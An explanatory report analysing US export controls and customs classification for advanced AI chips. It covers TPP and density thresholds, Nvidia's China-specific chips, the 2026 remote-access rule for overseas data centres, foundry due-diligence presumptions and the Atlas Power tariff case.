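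Exporters need a licence to send 3A090 chips to countries that raise national security or missile concerns or are under a US arms embargo, apart from some close partners. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that buyers there will divert chips elsewhere. Companies with US headquarters are exempt in those five countries if the exporter meets reporting requirements. A shipment to Germany normally needs no licence, unless the recipient is, for example, a subsidiary of a Chinese company.

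ECCN 4A090 extends the control to general-purpose computers and circuit boards that contain such chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records a request to leave out civilian products with only one controlled chip. BIS refused, because exporters could then avoid the chip control by building the chip into a larger product. But it doesn't classify a DNA sequencing machine as a computer, whatever chip it contains. Some products, such as computers with encryption functions, already had entries elsewhere on the list, so BIS added a paragraph ending in ".z" to nine of those entries for items that reach the same performance. An AI server can therefore fall under one of several ECCNs, depending on its other functions.

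### TPP and performance density

The 2023 rule defines total processing performance as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations a chip can do per second. In each one, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Running or training a neural network consists mostly of these operations. The industry counts each one as two operations, so the speed on the data sheet is normally 2 × MacTOPS. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies.

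Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, can do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 312 × 16 = 4,992. With 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, and 624 × 8 also gives 4,992. Multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher or lower merely because it works with shorter numbers. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

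To prevent disputes over data sheets, the rules also require exporters to use the chip's theoretical peak speed for "dense" arithmetic, even if real programs never reach it. Nvidia advertises a doubled speed for the A100, which would give a TPP of 9,984, but it applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros arranged in a set pattern.

Performance density is the second score:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in mm²

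The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. Only logic dies with modern, three-dimensional transistors count towards the area, so a designer can't dilute the score by adding a cheap slab of older silicon. (For a chip made entirely with older, flat transistors, the area is zero and the formula has no answer, but such chips are rarely fast enough for this to matter.)

The thresholds date from October 2023 and do not appear to have changed since.

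| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Paragraph 3A090.c also covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips. This memory can't run a model by itself, but competitive AI chips need it. BIS added the paragraph in December 2024, partly to delay China's development of advanced AI, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

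The next table applies the formulas to five Nvidia chips, using the company's published speeds and approximate die areas. Nvidia hasn't published a die area for the H20, but analysts generally think it uses the same silicon as the H200.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
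| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Not covered |
| RTX 4090 | 330.3 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | 3A090.a |
| RTX 4090 D | 294.2 | 4,707 | 609 | 7.7 | Not covered, as a gaming product |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |

The A100 exceeds the main threshold by only 4%, and its density of 6.0 is barely above the 5.92 cutoff. BIS seems to have set these numbers to include a chip it already wanted to control.

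### The A800 and H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first controlled these chips in a rule that took effect in stages between 7 and 21 October 2022 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). BIS later described the aim as keeping certain foreign military and intelligence services from developing advanced weapons models and advanced AI.

The 2022 version of 3A090 covered a chip only if it met two conditions. The first was a score of at least 4,800, calculated in much the same way as TPP. The second was an interconnect bandwidth (the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips) of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The technical reason for the bandwidth condition was that engineers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and those chips constantly share results, so slow links leave fast processors idle.

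The A100 had a bandwidth of exactly 600 GB/s. Within weeks of 3A090's announcement, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but a bandwidth of 400 GB/s. In 2023 it also reduced the bandwidth of the H100, a chip about three times as fast as the A100, and called the result the H800. Neither the A800 nor the H800 needed a licence under 3A090.

Slower links limited AI training less than BIS had hoped, because engineers can arrange the work so that chips exchange less data or exchange it while they calculate. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. BIS had already concluded in its 2023 rule that some chips outside the control offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

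### The H20 and what density can't stop

The October 2023 rule dropped the bandwidth condition, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself. As a result, the A800 and H800 could no longer be sold to China without a licence. BIS also added a density criterion to stop what it called a workaround, in which buyers could match a controlled chip by combining a larger number of smaller ones.

Suppose a designer splits the A100's work between three chips, each with a TPP of 1,664 and an area of 275 mm². Each chip is far below the 4,800 TPP threshold, but its density of about 6.05 puts it under 3A090.a. To escape 3A090 altogether as a data-centre product, each chip would need a density below 3.2, which means an area of more than 520 mm². The three would then use almost twice as much silicon as one A100, which makes this workaround expensive but not impossible. Four chips with a TPP of 1,248 each would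 escape at any density, because 3A090 doesn't cover chips with a TPP below 1,600. The main deterrent to splitting the work further is the cost of linking and powering many slow chips.

Unused silicon can also keep a cut-down chip outside the controls by lowering its density. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the October 2023 rule, is a large chip with much of its arithmetic capacity switched off. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 at which the first line of 3A090.b begins. The second line begins at 1,600, but it applies only to chips with a density of at least 3.2, and the H20's is 2.9. An equally fast chip on 600 mm² of silicon would have had a density of 3.9 and needed a licence.

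Neither score measures memory. A chip has to read a language model's weights to generate each fragment of an answer, and when it serves one user, this reading often takes most of its time. The H20 can read about 4,000 gigabytes per second from memory, and the fastest version of the A100 about 2,000. If a model's weights take up 70 gigabytes, the H20 can read them all about 57 times a second and the A100 about 29 times. The H20 could therefore answer a single user roughly twice as fast, with less than half the TPP. This made it a good chip for running large models, though it was a poor one for training them. Its speed advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip then does more arithmetic each time it reads the weights.

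### "Designed or marketed" for data centres

A note to 3A090 exempts a chip if its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centres and its total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800. Without the note, the control would come to cover ordinary graphics cards as they got faster.

The RTX 4090 is a gaming card that Nvidia doesn't market for data centres. Its TPP is 5,285, so the exemption doesn't apply, and a desktop computer that contains one seems to fall under 4A090. The 2023 rule softened this result with a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which let an exporter to China notify BIS of a planned sale of such a card and find out within 25 days whether the sale could go ahead. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes this as a notification requirement for a small number of high-end gaming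 chips.

Nvidia then released the RTX 4090 D for the Chinese market, with about a tenth of the processing cores switched off, which brought the TPP down to about 4,700. The card's density of 7.7 is higher than the A100's, and a data-centre chip with the same TPP and density would fall under 3A090.a. Because the card is a gaming product with a TPP below 4,800, 3A090 does not cover it.

This test resembles the EU AI Act's "intended purpose", because it depends on what the maker says and does before the sale. If a company in Shenzhen buys 500 gaming cards and installs them in server racks, the cards don't become data-centre chips under the note. They have less memory and slower links than real data-centre chips, but people do run AI models on them, so the test misses buyers who accept those drawbacks. The control also covers too much, because its fixed limit of 4,800 applies even to cards bought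 for playing games. BIS apparently expected this over-coverage to grow, since it asked for comments on how to exclude more chips that are of little use for training large AI systems.

### Control by letter

Nvidia sold its H20 chip in China for more than a year. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes three BIS rules on advanced chips, one issued in December 2024 and two in January 2025. None of them stopped these sales. On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia disclosed this in a securities filing and said it expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments.

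According to the filing, the requirement also covered any other Nvidia chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two. BIS had removed interconnect bandwidth from the published test in 2023, so the requirement made it relevant again, but only for a company that had been told about it. Nvidia's competitor AMD announced that its MI308 chip faced a similar requirement.

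Such a letter, like the later order against Anthropic's models, takes effect at once and can name a product, so officials don't need a general test. The controls on Nvidia's chips began the same way, with a letter about the A100 and H100 in August 2022, six weeks before the first rule. But nobody else can read the letter. In May 2025, a start-up with a chip just like the H20 could have checked the published list and found its product below every threshold, with no way to know that the government objected to such chips. The requirement became public only because Nvidia and AMD have to tell their shareholders about large losses.

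In July 2025, after the H20 letter, Nvidia reported that the government had assured it of licences for the chip after all.

### Loophole or compliance?

People who call the A800 and H20 loopholes point to the purpose of the controls. BIS wanted to restrict China's ability to train advanced models with military uses, and Nvidia sold chips whose obvious use was training or running such models. A chip that scores 2,368 when the limit is 2,400 was designed to stay under the limit. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if companies redesigned a chip around a particular threshold in a way that enabled AI, she would control it the next day.

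Nvidia's defenders reply that the company followed the rules as written when it designed the H20, and that staying just below a numerical threshold is no more evasion than driving just below the speed limit. BIS consulted industry extensively through its technical advisory committees when it revised the numbers, and it told commenters that it wanted the controls to be as focused as possible. It could have chosen 2,000 instead of 2,400. When a commenter suggested in 2023 that companies' own compliance programmes reduced the need for new controls, BIS answered that such programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written".

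The A800 had the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and only somewhat less bandwidth, so the 2022 rule failed at its own purpose, and "loophole" is a reasonable word for the gap. The 2023 rule achieved most of what a limit on TPP could achieve, since the H20 had about 85% less arithmetic speed than the H100 and so was much weaker on the measure the government had chosen. The H20's strength was its memory, which the rule didn't measure, and critics of the H20 mostly object to the choice of TPP as the measure.

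In both cases Nvidia acted lawfully, and the government's remedy was to change the limit. Changing it by letter, after Nvidia had built up billions of dollars of inventory, was hard on the company. But designing a product to fall 32 points below a limit carries an obvious risk that the limit will change.

### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain exports to China and Macau. A chip qualifies for this review if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000, its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it was already on sale in the United States. The rule lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

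The H200 is still a 3A090.a chip, with more than three times the TPP that puts a chip there. Only its chance of getting a licence changed. It also has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, which the government had stopped by letter nine months earlier, so the change reflects a new policy on China and not a better way of identifying AI chips. The new ceiling again looks as if officials began with the products. AMD's published speed gives the MI325X a TPP of about 20,900, less than 1% below the limit. (A US tariff on certain AI chips, announced the same month, also uses TPP.)

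The rule sets conditions unrelated to the chip's capabilities. An applicant must certify that sales to China won't delay orders from American customers, and shipments of a product such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers so that barred companies can't use the chips remotely.

An independent laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment, in the United States, to confirm the chips' performance. Under the ordinary system, the exporter calculates the score and BIS may never check it. Laboratory testing provides an independent check, but it can't show how the buyer will use the chips.

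The more lenient policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. If the software firm from the earlier example had its head office in Shanghai and a branch in Dublin, BIS would review an application to send an H200 to Shanghai case by case, but would presume that it should deny one for Dublin. This is strange for a rule meant to keep chips from the wrong users, since the same firm would receive the chip in either city and Irish officials are presumably easier to work with.

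### What a foundry has to presume

To apply these rules, an exporter must know the chip's score. Most chip designers don't own factories, so they send their designs to a foundry such as TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea. A separate company often packages the chip, putting the finished die into a casing with its connections and sometimes its memory. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) notes that foundries can find it difficult to determine the right ECCN for what they make. A dishonest customer could also describe an AI chip as something harmless.

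In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) introduced a presumption that certain logic chips fall under 3A090.a and are meant for data centres. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that the presumption covers chips made with a "16/14 nanometer" or more advanced process, or with three-dimensional transistors. Foundries and packaging companies therefore have to consider the presumption for a great many chips used in phones, cars and cameras.

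The rule offered three ways to overcome the presumption:

- BIS has approved or authorised the chip's designer.
- The foundry itself verifies that the finished chip has fewer transistors than a set limit.
- A packaging company approved by BIS does the packaging and verifies the count.

The limit is 30 billion transistors in the basic case. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* reports that it can be as high as about 40 billion, depending on the year of export and whether the chip includes high-bandwidth memory. For comparison, the A100 has 54 billion. Transistor count is a cruder proxy than TPP because it doesn't measure what the transistors do, but a factory can estimate it from the physical chip without relying on the designer's account.

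According to CSIS, a second purpose, besides correct classification, is to give the US government direct oversight of designers and packaging companies. That purpose became more prominent in November 2026. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in the Korean trade press, explains that small designers without approved status had mostly relied on the two routes based on transistor counts. BIS has now closed those routes to designers that are located or have an ultimate parent in countries of concern such as China and Russia, and to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. These designers need BIS's approval or authorisation, or the exporter needs a licence.

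According to 이, the change targets Chinese-funded shell companies in South-East Asia that split an AI chip design into pieces, each below the transistor limit, and have foundries in South Korea or Taiwan make them. The old test applied to each chip separately, so every piece would have passed.

The new version is harder to evade, but it catches many more chips that are not data-centre AI chips. Suppose a start-up in Penang designs a chip with 8 billion transistors that spots faulty bottles on a conveyor belt, and a Korean foundry makes it with a 14-nanometre process. Until November, an approved packaging company could count the transistors and ship the chip without a licence. Now BIS presumes that it is a data-centre AI chip, and even a TPP as low as 100 would not overcome the presumption. A start-up in Munich with an identical design could still use the transistor count, because the classification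 of these chips depends partly on where the designer is based.

The start-up can apply to become an approved designer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended the deadline for the current round of applications to 31 December 2026, after which an applicant may count as authorised for 180 days. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean, including Samsung, and they could lose work they got because their approval let small designers ship quickly.

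### Why the multilateral list doesn't settle the matter

Many countries base their control lists on the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states agree on which civilian goods with military uses they should each control. The United States adds these decisions to its own list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018) did this for decisions made about ten months earlier. However, the United States created entry 3A090 on its own, outside Wassenaar.

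The Wassenaar list covers powerful computers, but it scores them by Adjusted Peak Performance, which counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. Scientists need that precision to simulate a nuclear explosion or the climate. Neural networks work well with 16 or 8 bits, and designers of AI chips often leave out most of the 64-bit circuits. The H20 performs about one trillion 64-bit operations per second, so it would score roughly 1. The limit for a computer is 70, so even a standard server with eight H20s would be far below it.

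Adding a TPP test to the shared list would require consensus, so Russia, a member, could block it. China and Taiwan are not members, so an agreement would not bind Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Each member also decides for itself whether to grant a licence.

Some governments have acted without waiting for agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the multilateral export control group. In September 2025 the European Commission added advanced computing chips to the EU's common control list, along with other items that Wassenaar members had discussed but could not adopt because some members objected. In July 2025 Malaysia announced that anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of US origin, or moving them through the country, would need a permit. Because this rule depends on the technology's origin, it would not cover a Chinese chip of the same speed.

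The US list can apply abroad, even where no local list covers AI chips. Under the foreign direct product rule, the EAR can cover a chip made entirely outside the United States if its production relied on certain American technology or equipment, as production of nearly all advanced chips does. Morrison Foerster considers it a major development that the November 2026 rule kept this provision's worldwide reach for advanced computing items while repealing most of the framework that had introduced that reach. A Korean foundry making a chip for a Malaysian designer may therefore have to classify it under the US list before checking Korea's own.

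## Do export controls cover chips used remotely?

Until November 2026, US export controls mostly didn't cover chips used remotely. A Chinese company that couldn't buy an H200 could rent one in Singapore and run its programs on it from Shanghai. The data centre might have needed a licence to get the chip, but once the chip was lawfully in place, the rules put few limits on who could log in.

### Renting as a service

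Export controls apply to goods, software and technology that leave a country or change hands abroad. A customer who rents computing power receives none of these. The chip stays in the data center, and only the customer's data and results cross the border. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS similarly concluded that no export took place if foreigners used a program on an American server without downloading it or receiving any code or controlled technology.

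This position became awkward once BIS started to control chips because of what people can compute with them. Under a rule that Crowell & Moring date to November 2023, the Dublin branch of a Shanghai software firm can't receive an advanced chip without a licence. But an Irish data centre could buy the same chip and rent the branch remote access to all of its computing power.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had restricted remote use in narrower ways before. In May 2025 it warned that exporters might need a licence if they knew a cloud provider would train models on behalf of Chinese companies for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS's January 2026 policy on sales of the H200 chip to China requires applicants to list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

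The best-known suspected case involves Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, with some of the chips possibly going to China. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports a suspicion that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access. Sending the chips to China without a licence would have broken the rules, but on BIS's 2009 reading, selling remote access to them generally would not.

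### How section 744.24 works

Section 744.24, added by the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence for the chips if they are going to a data centre that will rent out enough computing power to certain companies. The rule does not redefine renting as an export. Wiley therefore considers that it narrows BIS's old position without entirely overturning it.

Someone who exports chips, or passes them on abroad, has to ask five questions:

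1. **Are the items covered?** The section applies to 3A090 chips, though not to high-bandwidth memory, and to 4A090 computers, their ".z" equivalents, and associated software and technology. An American chip inside a foreign-made server counts however small its share of the server's value.
2. **Who will use them?** The relevant customers are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The data centre itself can be in any foreign country.
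3. **How much computing power will those customers get?** The limit is 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", at one data centre or across several linked ones.
4. **Does the exporter know this?** Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so deliberately not asking is no defence.
5. **Does the exception for commercial recommender systems apply?**

If the exporter needs a licence, BIS decides case by case, with no presumption of refusal. Oddly, BIS would apply a presumption of refusal to a licence to ship one H200 to the Dublin branch, but not to a licence to ship a thousand to a neighbouring data centre that wants to rent them to the branch.

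The headquarters test clearly covers the Dublin branch, because its parent is headquartered in China. It doesn't cover an American company's laboratory in Shanghai, even though the people using the chips would be in China. The January policy would cover the laboratory, because it applies to remote users based on their location as well as their parent's headquarters. A start-up could also move its head office from Shanghai to Singapore and leave its engineers behind. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres to investigate direct and indirect ownership or control, which should expose a move made only on paper, but a founder who really relocates may escape the headquarters test.

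A later change in a chip's use or user can also require a licence. The EAR's term "transfer (in-country)" covers such changes within a foreign country, even if the chip doesn't move. If an Irish data centre buys 2,000 H200s to serve European banks and rents them to a Shanghai company a year later, it needs a licence at that point. Morrison Foerster note that this applies even to an operator that had no part in the original purchase.

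A data centre **already providing** this much computing power to such companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS may have chosen that threat because the chips are already abroad and their use isn't changing, so there is arguably no export or transfer to license. An operator that ignored the deadline could keep running its current chips but might not be able to buy the next generation.

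### What 12,000,000 TPP buys

An H200 has a TPP of 15,824, so it takes 759 of them to exceed the limit. That is between ten and eleven racks like the 72-chip one in Texas. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have a TPP of around 40,000 each in its rack-sized systems, so about 300 of them, or just over four racks, reach the limit.

A customer below the limit could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3, which was one of the strongest open-weight models when it came out. DeepSeek reported that V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which do arithmetic about as fast as H200s. At the same efficiency, 758 H200s would finish the job in roughly five months. A customer below the limit could not keep up with laboratories that train on tens of thousands of chips.

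The limit applies to computing speed, regardless of how long a customer rents the chips. A customer that rents 758 H200s for a year gets 9,096 chip-months of computing without triggering the rule, while one that rents 7,580 for a month gets less computing but is ten times over the limit. BIS may care about speed because faster training produces a model sooner, but the customer that rents for a year can train a larger model.

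A data centre filled only with H20s seems to be outside the rule, whatever its size. Ten thousand H20s would have a combined TPP of 23.7 million, nearly twice the limit, but section 744.24 covers only listed items, and the H20 just misses the criteria for 3A090. This could be a substantial gap for running models, which is what the H20 does best.

### The exception for recommender systems

A recommender system predicts what somebody will click on, watch or buy. BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems" and gives as examples the ones that online retailers and social media companies use. It exempts them because, it says, these functions "do not pose the same national security threat".

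Suppose a Chinese shopping company rents 2,000 H200s in Frankfurt. The data centre needs a licence if the company uses them to train a chatbot, but not if it uses them to decide which shoes to show each visitor. The data centre would apparently also need a licence if a Chinese carmaker rented the chips to simulate crashes, even though that need not involve AI. The chips' classification is the same in each case, and whether a licence is needed depends on the program they run.

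The two examples cover the obvious cases but not a shopping assistant that chats with customers and suggests products. The assistant is commercial and makes recommendations, but it runs on a language model that the company could also use to write software.

A data centre operator might be able to tell from power use and memory traffic that a customer is running an older recommender system, without seeing the customer's data. These systems are fairly distinctive because much of the model consists of huge tables with a row of numbers for each user and product, so the chips spend a lot of their time fetching numbers from memory and relatively little multiplying them.

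Newer recommender systems are harder to distinguish from language models. In 2024, researchers at Meta described recommender systems with up to 1.5 trillion parameters that predict a user's next action from their earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next fragment of text. The arithmetic is so similar that a cloud provider probably couldn't tell the two apart from power readings alone. It could by inspecting the training data, since shopping histories look nothing like web pages, but customers are reluctant to reveal their trade secrets and their users' personal data.

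The customer's name doesn't help much either, because a company may do several kinds of computing. ByteDance, the Beijing company that created TikTok, is known for its recommendation algorithm but also develops large language models. A data centre operator will probably ask for a written promise about how the chips will be used and look for signs that contradict it. The promise can quickly become false, because switching from recommendations to a language model requires only different software.

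The exception is also hard to reconcile with BIS's list of dangers, which includes "weaponized disinformation". A social media recommender selects which posts millions of people see, and fear that China could influence that selection was one reason Congress passed a law in 2024 to force the sale of TikTok's American business. BIS could answer that it is worried about models that write disinformation. But that answer would judge recommendation harmless by considering only one kind of threat, and the exception makes most sense as a way to avoid restricting ordinary online commerce.

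### Splitting the chips between sites

A firm could get around a limit on a single data centre by renting chips in two. Suppose the Shanghai firm rents 700 H200s in Dublin and 700 in Oslo from the same operator. Each site provides about 11.1 million TPP, which is below the limit, and together they provide about 22.2 million.

The total counts if the sites are linked. Morrison Foerster says sites are linked if a network lets them pool resources, share work and copy data between them so that they operate as one. Many cloud companies run their sites this way. But if sites must do all three to count as linked, an operator could let customers run one job across two sites without copying data between them, and argue that the sites aren't linked.

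The firm could instead rent from two unrelated operators and connect the sites itself over the internet, using training methods in which distant groups of chips exchange results only occasionally. This is slower than training in one building, but neither operator would necessarily know about the other, and whether the section applies depends on what an operator knows. Running a finished model is even easier to split, because copies of the model never have to communicate. The firm can put a copy in each of ten cities and send each user to the nearest one.

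If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H200s at one site, neither exceeds the limit alone. BIS's explanation refers to access for "an entity" in one place and "companies" in others, so a cautious operator should count their chips together. Morrison Foerster also suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they provide to such customers from the rest. That would presumably make it easier to show how much those customers can use, which is hard if all customers share one pool of 20,000 chips.

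### Buying answers instead of computing power

A company can also pay to use a model that somebody else runs, sending questions and receiving answers without ever controlling a chip. Section 744.24 could still apply, because it covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power provided "to or for" a company. The wording seems broad enough to include a model service that does a very large amount of work for one Chinese customer.

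Few customers would reach the limit this way. If a model uses 100 billion weights for each fragment of text, with two operations per weight, and the chips run at a fifth of their peak speed, 758 H200s could produce about 750,000 fragments a second. A bank whose staff ask a chatbot for help would use a tiny fraction of that, though a popular phone app might use more. The provider would also have to convert a bill for text into a number of chips, and the result would depend on which model answered and how efficiently it ran.

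The amount of computing is a poor measure of what the customer gains here. A company can train its own model on a stronger model's answers and acquire some of the stronger model's abilities with relatively little computing. It can also ask a capable model a few hundred questions about a cyberattack. Both are closer to the dangers BIS describes than heavy use of a model for customer service, but a limit on TPP is unlikely to catch either.

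### Is the rule a good idea?

BIS calls the control "a logical extension" of its limits on shipments, and the argument is persuasive. If the danger is that a Chinese company will train a model for military use, it hardly matters who owns the data center. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been exploiting such loopholes for years.

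A rented chip is easier to control than a shipped one. The operator can cut off a customer within minutes, but a supplier can't recall a chip it has shipped to Shanghai. Customers who lose access may also turn to Chinese chips, which would give Chinese chipmakers the revenue that American suppliers lose. These are better arguments for monitoring the rental market, and perhaps tolerating some of it, than for ignoring it. Case-by-case licensing by BIS could allow that, depending on how many licences it grants.

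Industry has until 19 January 2027 to comment, four weeks before the deadline for existing services. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be central issues. The firm also says BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies are "contestable". Operators who relied on the 2009 opinion have reason to worry about any suggestion that their past conduct was unlawful.

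The government also made the rule in an unusual way. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The government put the rule into force before asking for public comments, so outsiders had no formal chance to point out problems beforehand, such as how to recognise a recommender system.

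### Bills in Congress

Section 744.24 requires a licence for an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country. It therefore doesn't seem to cover a sale within the United States, such as the sale of an H200 to a data centre in Texas, even if the data centre rents the chip to a company in Shanghai.

The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote access, meaning a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network. The House of Representatives passed one version in September 2024 and another in January 2026, the second by 369 votes to 22. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

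Its supporters argue that the current statute covers items but not access to them, and the 2009 opinion used the same reasoning. An operator challenging section 744.24 could quote those supporters. BIS could reply that the section licenses the movement and transfer of chips, which the statute plainly allows. That answer is strong for new shipments but weaker for a data centre whose chips arrived years ago and still serve the same customers.

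## How do customs codes and tariffs identify AI hardware?

Customs duties apply to goods that cross a border, so, like the old export rules, they don't cover remote use. When the Texas cloud company imports its rack of 72 chips, it has to declare a customs code for the rack, which determines the ordinary rate of duty. It declares a code for computers in general. The current edition of the Harmonized System (HS), the international list of customs codes, dates from 2022 and has no heading for AI. The edition that takes effect in January 2028 does not appear to add one. In January 2026 the United States taxed certain AI chips anyway, by attaching performance limits to ordinary computer codes.

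### How a product gets its code

The World Customs Organization maintains the Harmonized System (HS), which more than 200 countries and economies use. Every product falls under a six-digit code. The first two digits give the chapter (84 is mostly machinery), the first four give the heading (8471 is computers), and all six give the subheading (8471.50 is processing units). Countries can add their own digits. The US tariff schedule uses eight digits to set duties and ten to collect statistics.

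Importers have to follow six General Rules of Interpretation, in order. Under rule 1, they classify a product by the wording of the headings and the notes at the start of each section and chapter. They use the later rules only if rule 1 doesn't settle the code. Under rule 2, for instance, an unfinished article counts as the finished one if it has its "essential character". Under rule 3, a product that fits two headings goes under the more specific one. If that doesn't decide it, the product goes under the heading for the component that gives it its essential character, and failing that, under whichever heading comes last in the list. Rule 6 applies the same process to subheadings.

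For a computer, rule 1 usually settles the heading, because a note to chapter 84 defines an automatic data processing (ADP) machine. (It was Note 5(A) until 2022 and is now Note 6(A).) The machine must be able to:

1. store its program and the data it immediately needs to run it;
2. accept whatever programs the user wants, which the note calls being "freely programmed";
3. do arithmetic that the user specifies;
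4. run a program without human intervention, changing course by logical decisions along the way.

The definition doesn't require learning or inference, so a payroll server and a server that trains language models both meet it. A doorbell that recognises faces probably doesn't, even though it runs a neural network, because its owner can't install other programs on it. Another note assigns machines with a specific function other than data processing to the heading for that function, even if they contain a computer. So the more a product is dedicated to one AI task, the less likely it is to be classified as a computer.

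| Product | Usual code | Description of the code |
|---|---|---|
| AI server or rack | 8471.50 | Processing units of ADP machines |
| Accelerator board that plugs into a server | 8473.30, sometimes 8471.80 | Parts and accessories of ADP machines; other units of them |
| Loose AI chip | 8542.31 | Integrated circuits: processors and controllers |
| Electrical device with its own function and no heading of its own | 8543 | Machines "not specified or included elsewhere" in the chapter |
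| Industrial robot with an AI chip inside | 8479.50 | Industrial robots |

Under a 1996 World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on information technology, many countries charge no ordinary duty on computers, their parts or chips. Classifying a product under 8471 (computers) rather than 8473 (computer parts) therefore has little effect on the duty owed unless a government adds a special tariff, or an exemption from one, that covers only some codes.

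### Atlas Power and the board that couldn't draw

In 2021, Atlas Power was the largest cryptocurrency miner in North America to use graphics chips. It imported Nvidia CMP 170HX boards from China, which used a cut-down version of the chip in Nvidia's A100 to solve the mathematical puzzles that validate cryptocurrency transactions. The United States charged a 25% duty on the boards under section 301 of the Trade Act, the basis for many of its tariffs on Chinese goods. Atlas argued that the boards qualified for exclusions from that duty, and the dispute reached the US Court of International Trade as *Atlas Power LLC v. United States* (Wang, 2026).

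The court first had to decide which tariff code covered the boards. Customs had classified them under 8473.30, as computer parts. In court, the government argued instead for 8543.90, which covers parts of electrical machines that fit nowhere else. That classification would have ended Atlas's claim, because the exclusions applied only to goods in 8473.30.

The dispute was over whether Atlas's servers were "freely programmed". The government said they were not, because a custom version of the Linux operating system let them only mine. But the government's own expert testified that Atlas could replace that system with another, and that the boards didn't stop a computer from running a spreadsheet. Judge Lisa Wang found that the servers were ADP machines and that the boards, which work only when plugged into a computer, were parts of them. By the same reasoning, a server set up to run a single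 language model is still a computer if its owner could install something else.

Atlas then lost on the exclusions. There were three:

- boards "for rendering images onto computer screens", with the label "graphics processing modules" in brackets;
- boards that enhance a computer's graphics performance, with the label "accelerator modules";
- unfinished logic boards.

Nvidia's chip is called a graphics processing unit and works as an accelerator, so Atlas argued that the bracketed labels covered its boards whatever people used them for. Wang read the labels as only illustrating the descriptions before them. Those descriptions require a product to produce pictures, and Nvidia had deliberately disabled the features that do this and left out the display output.

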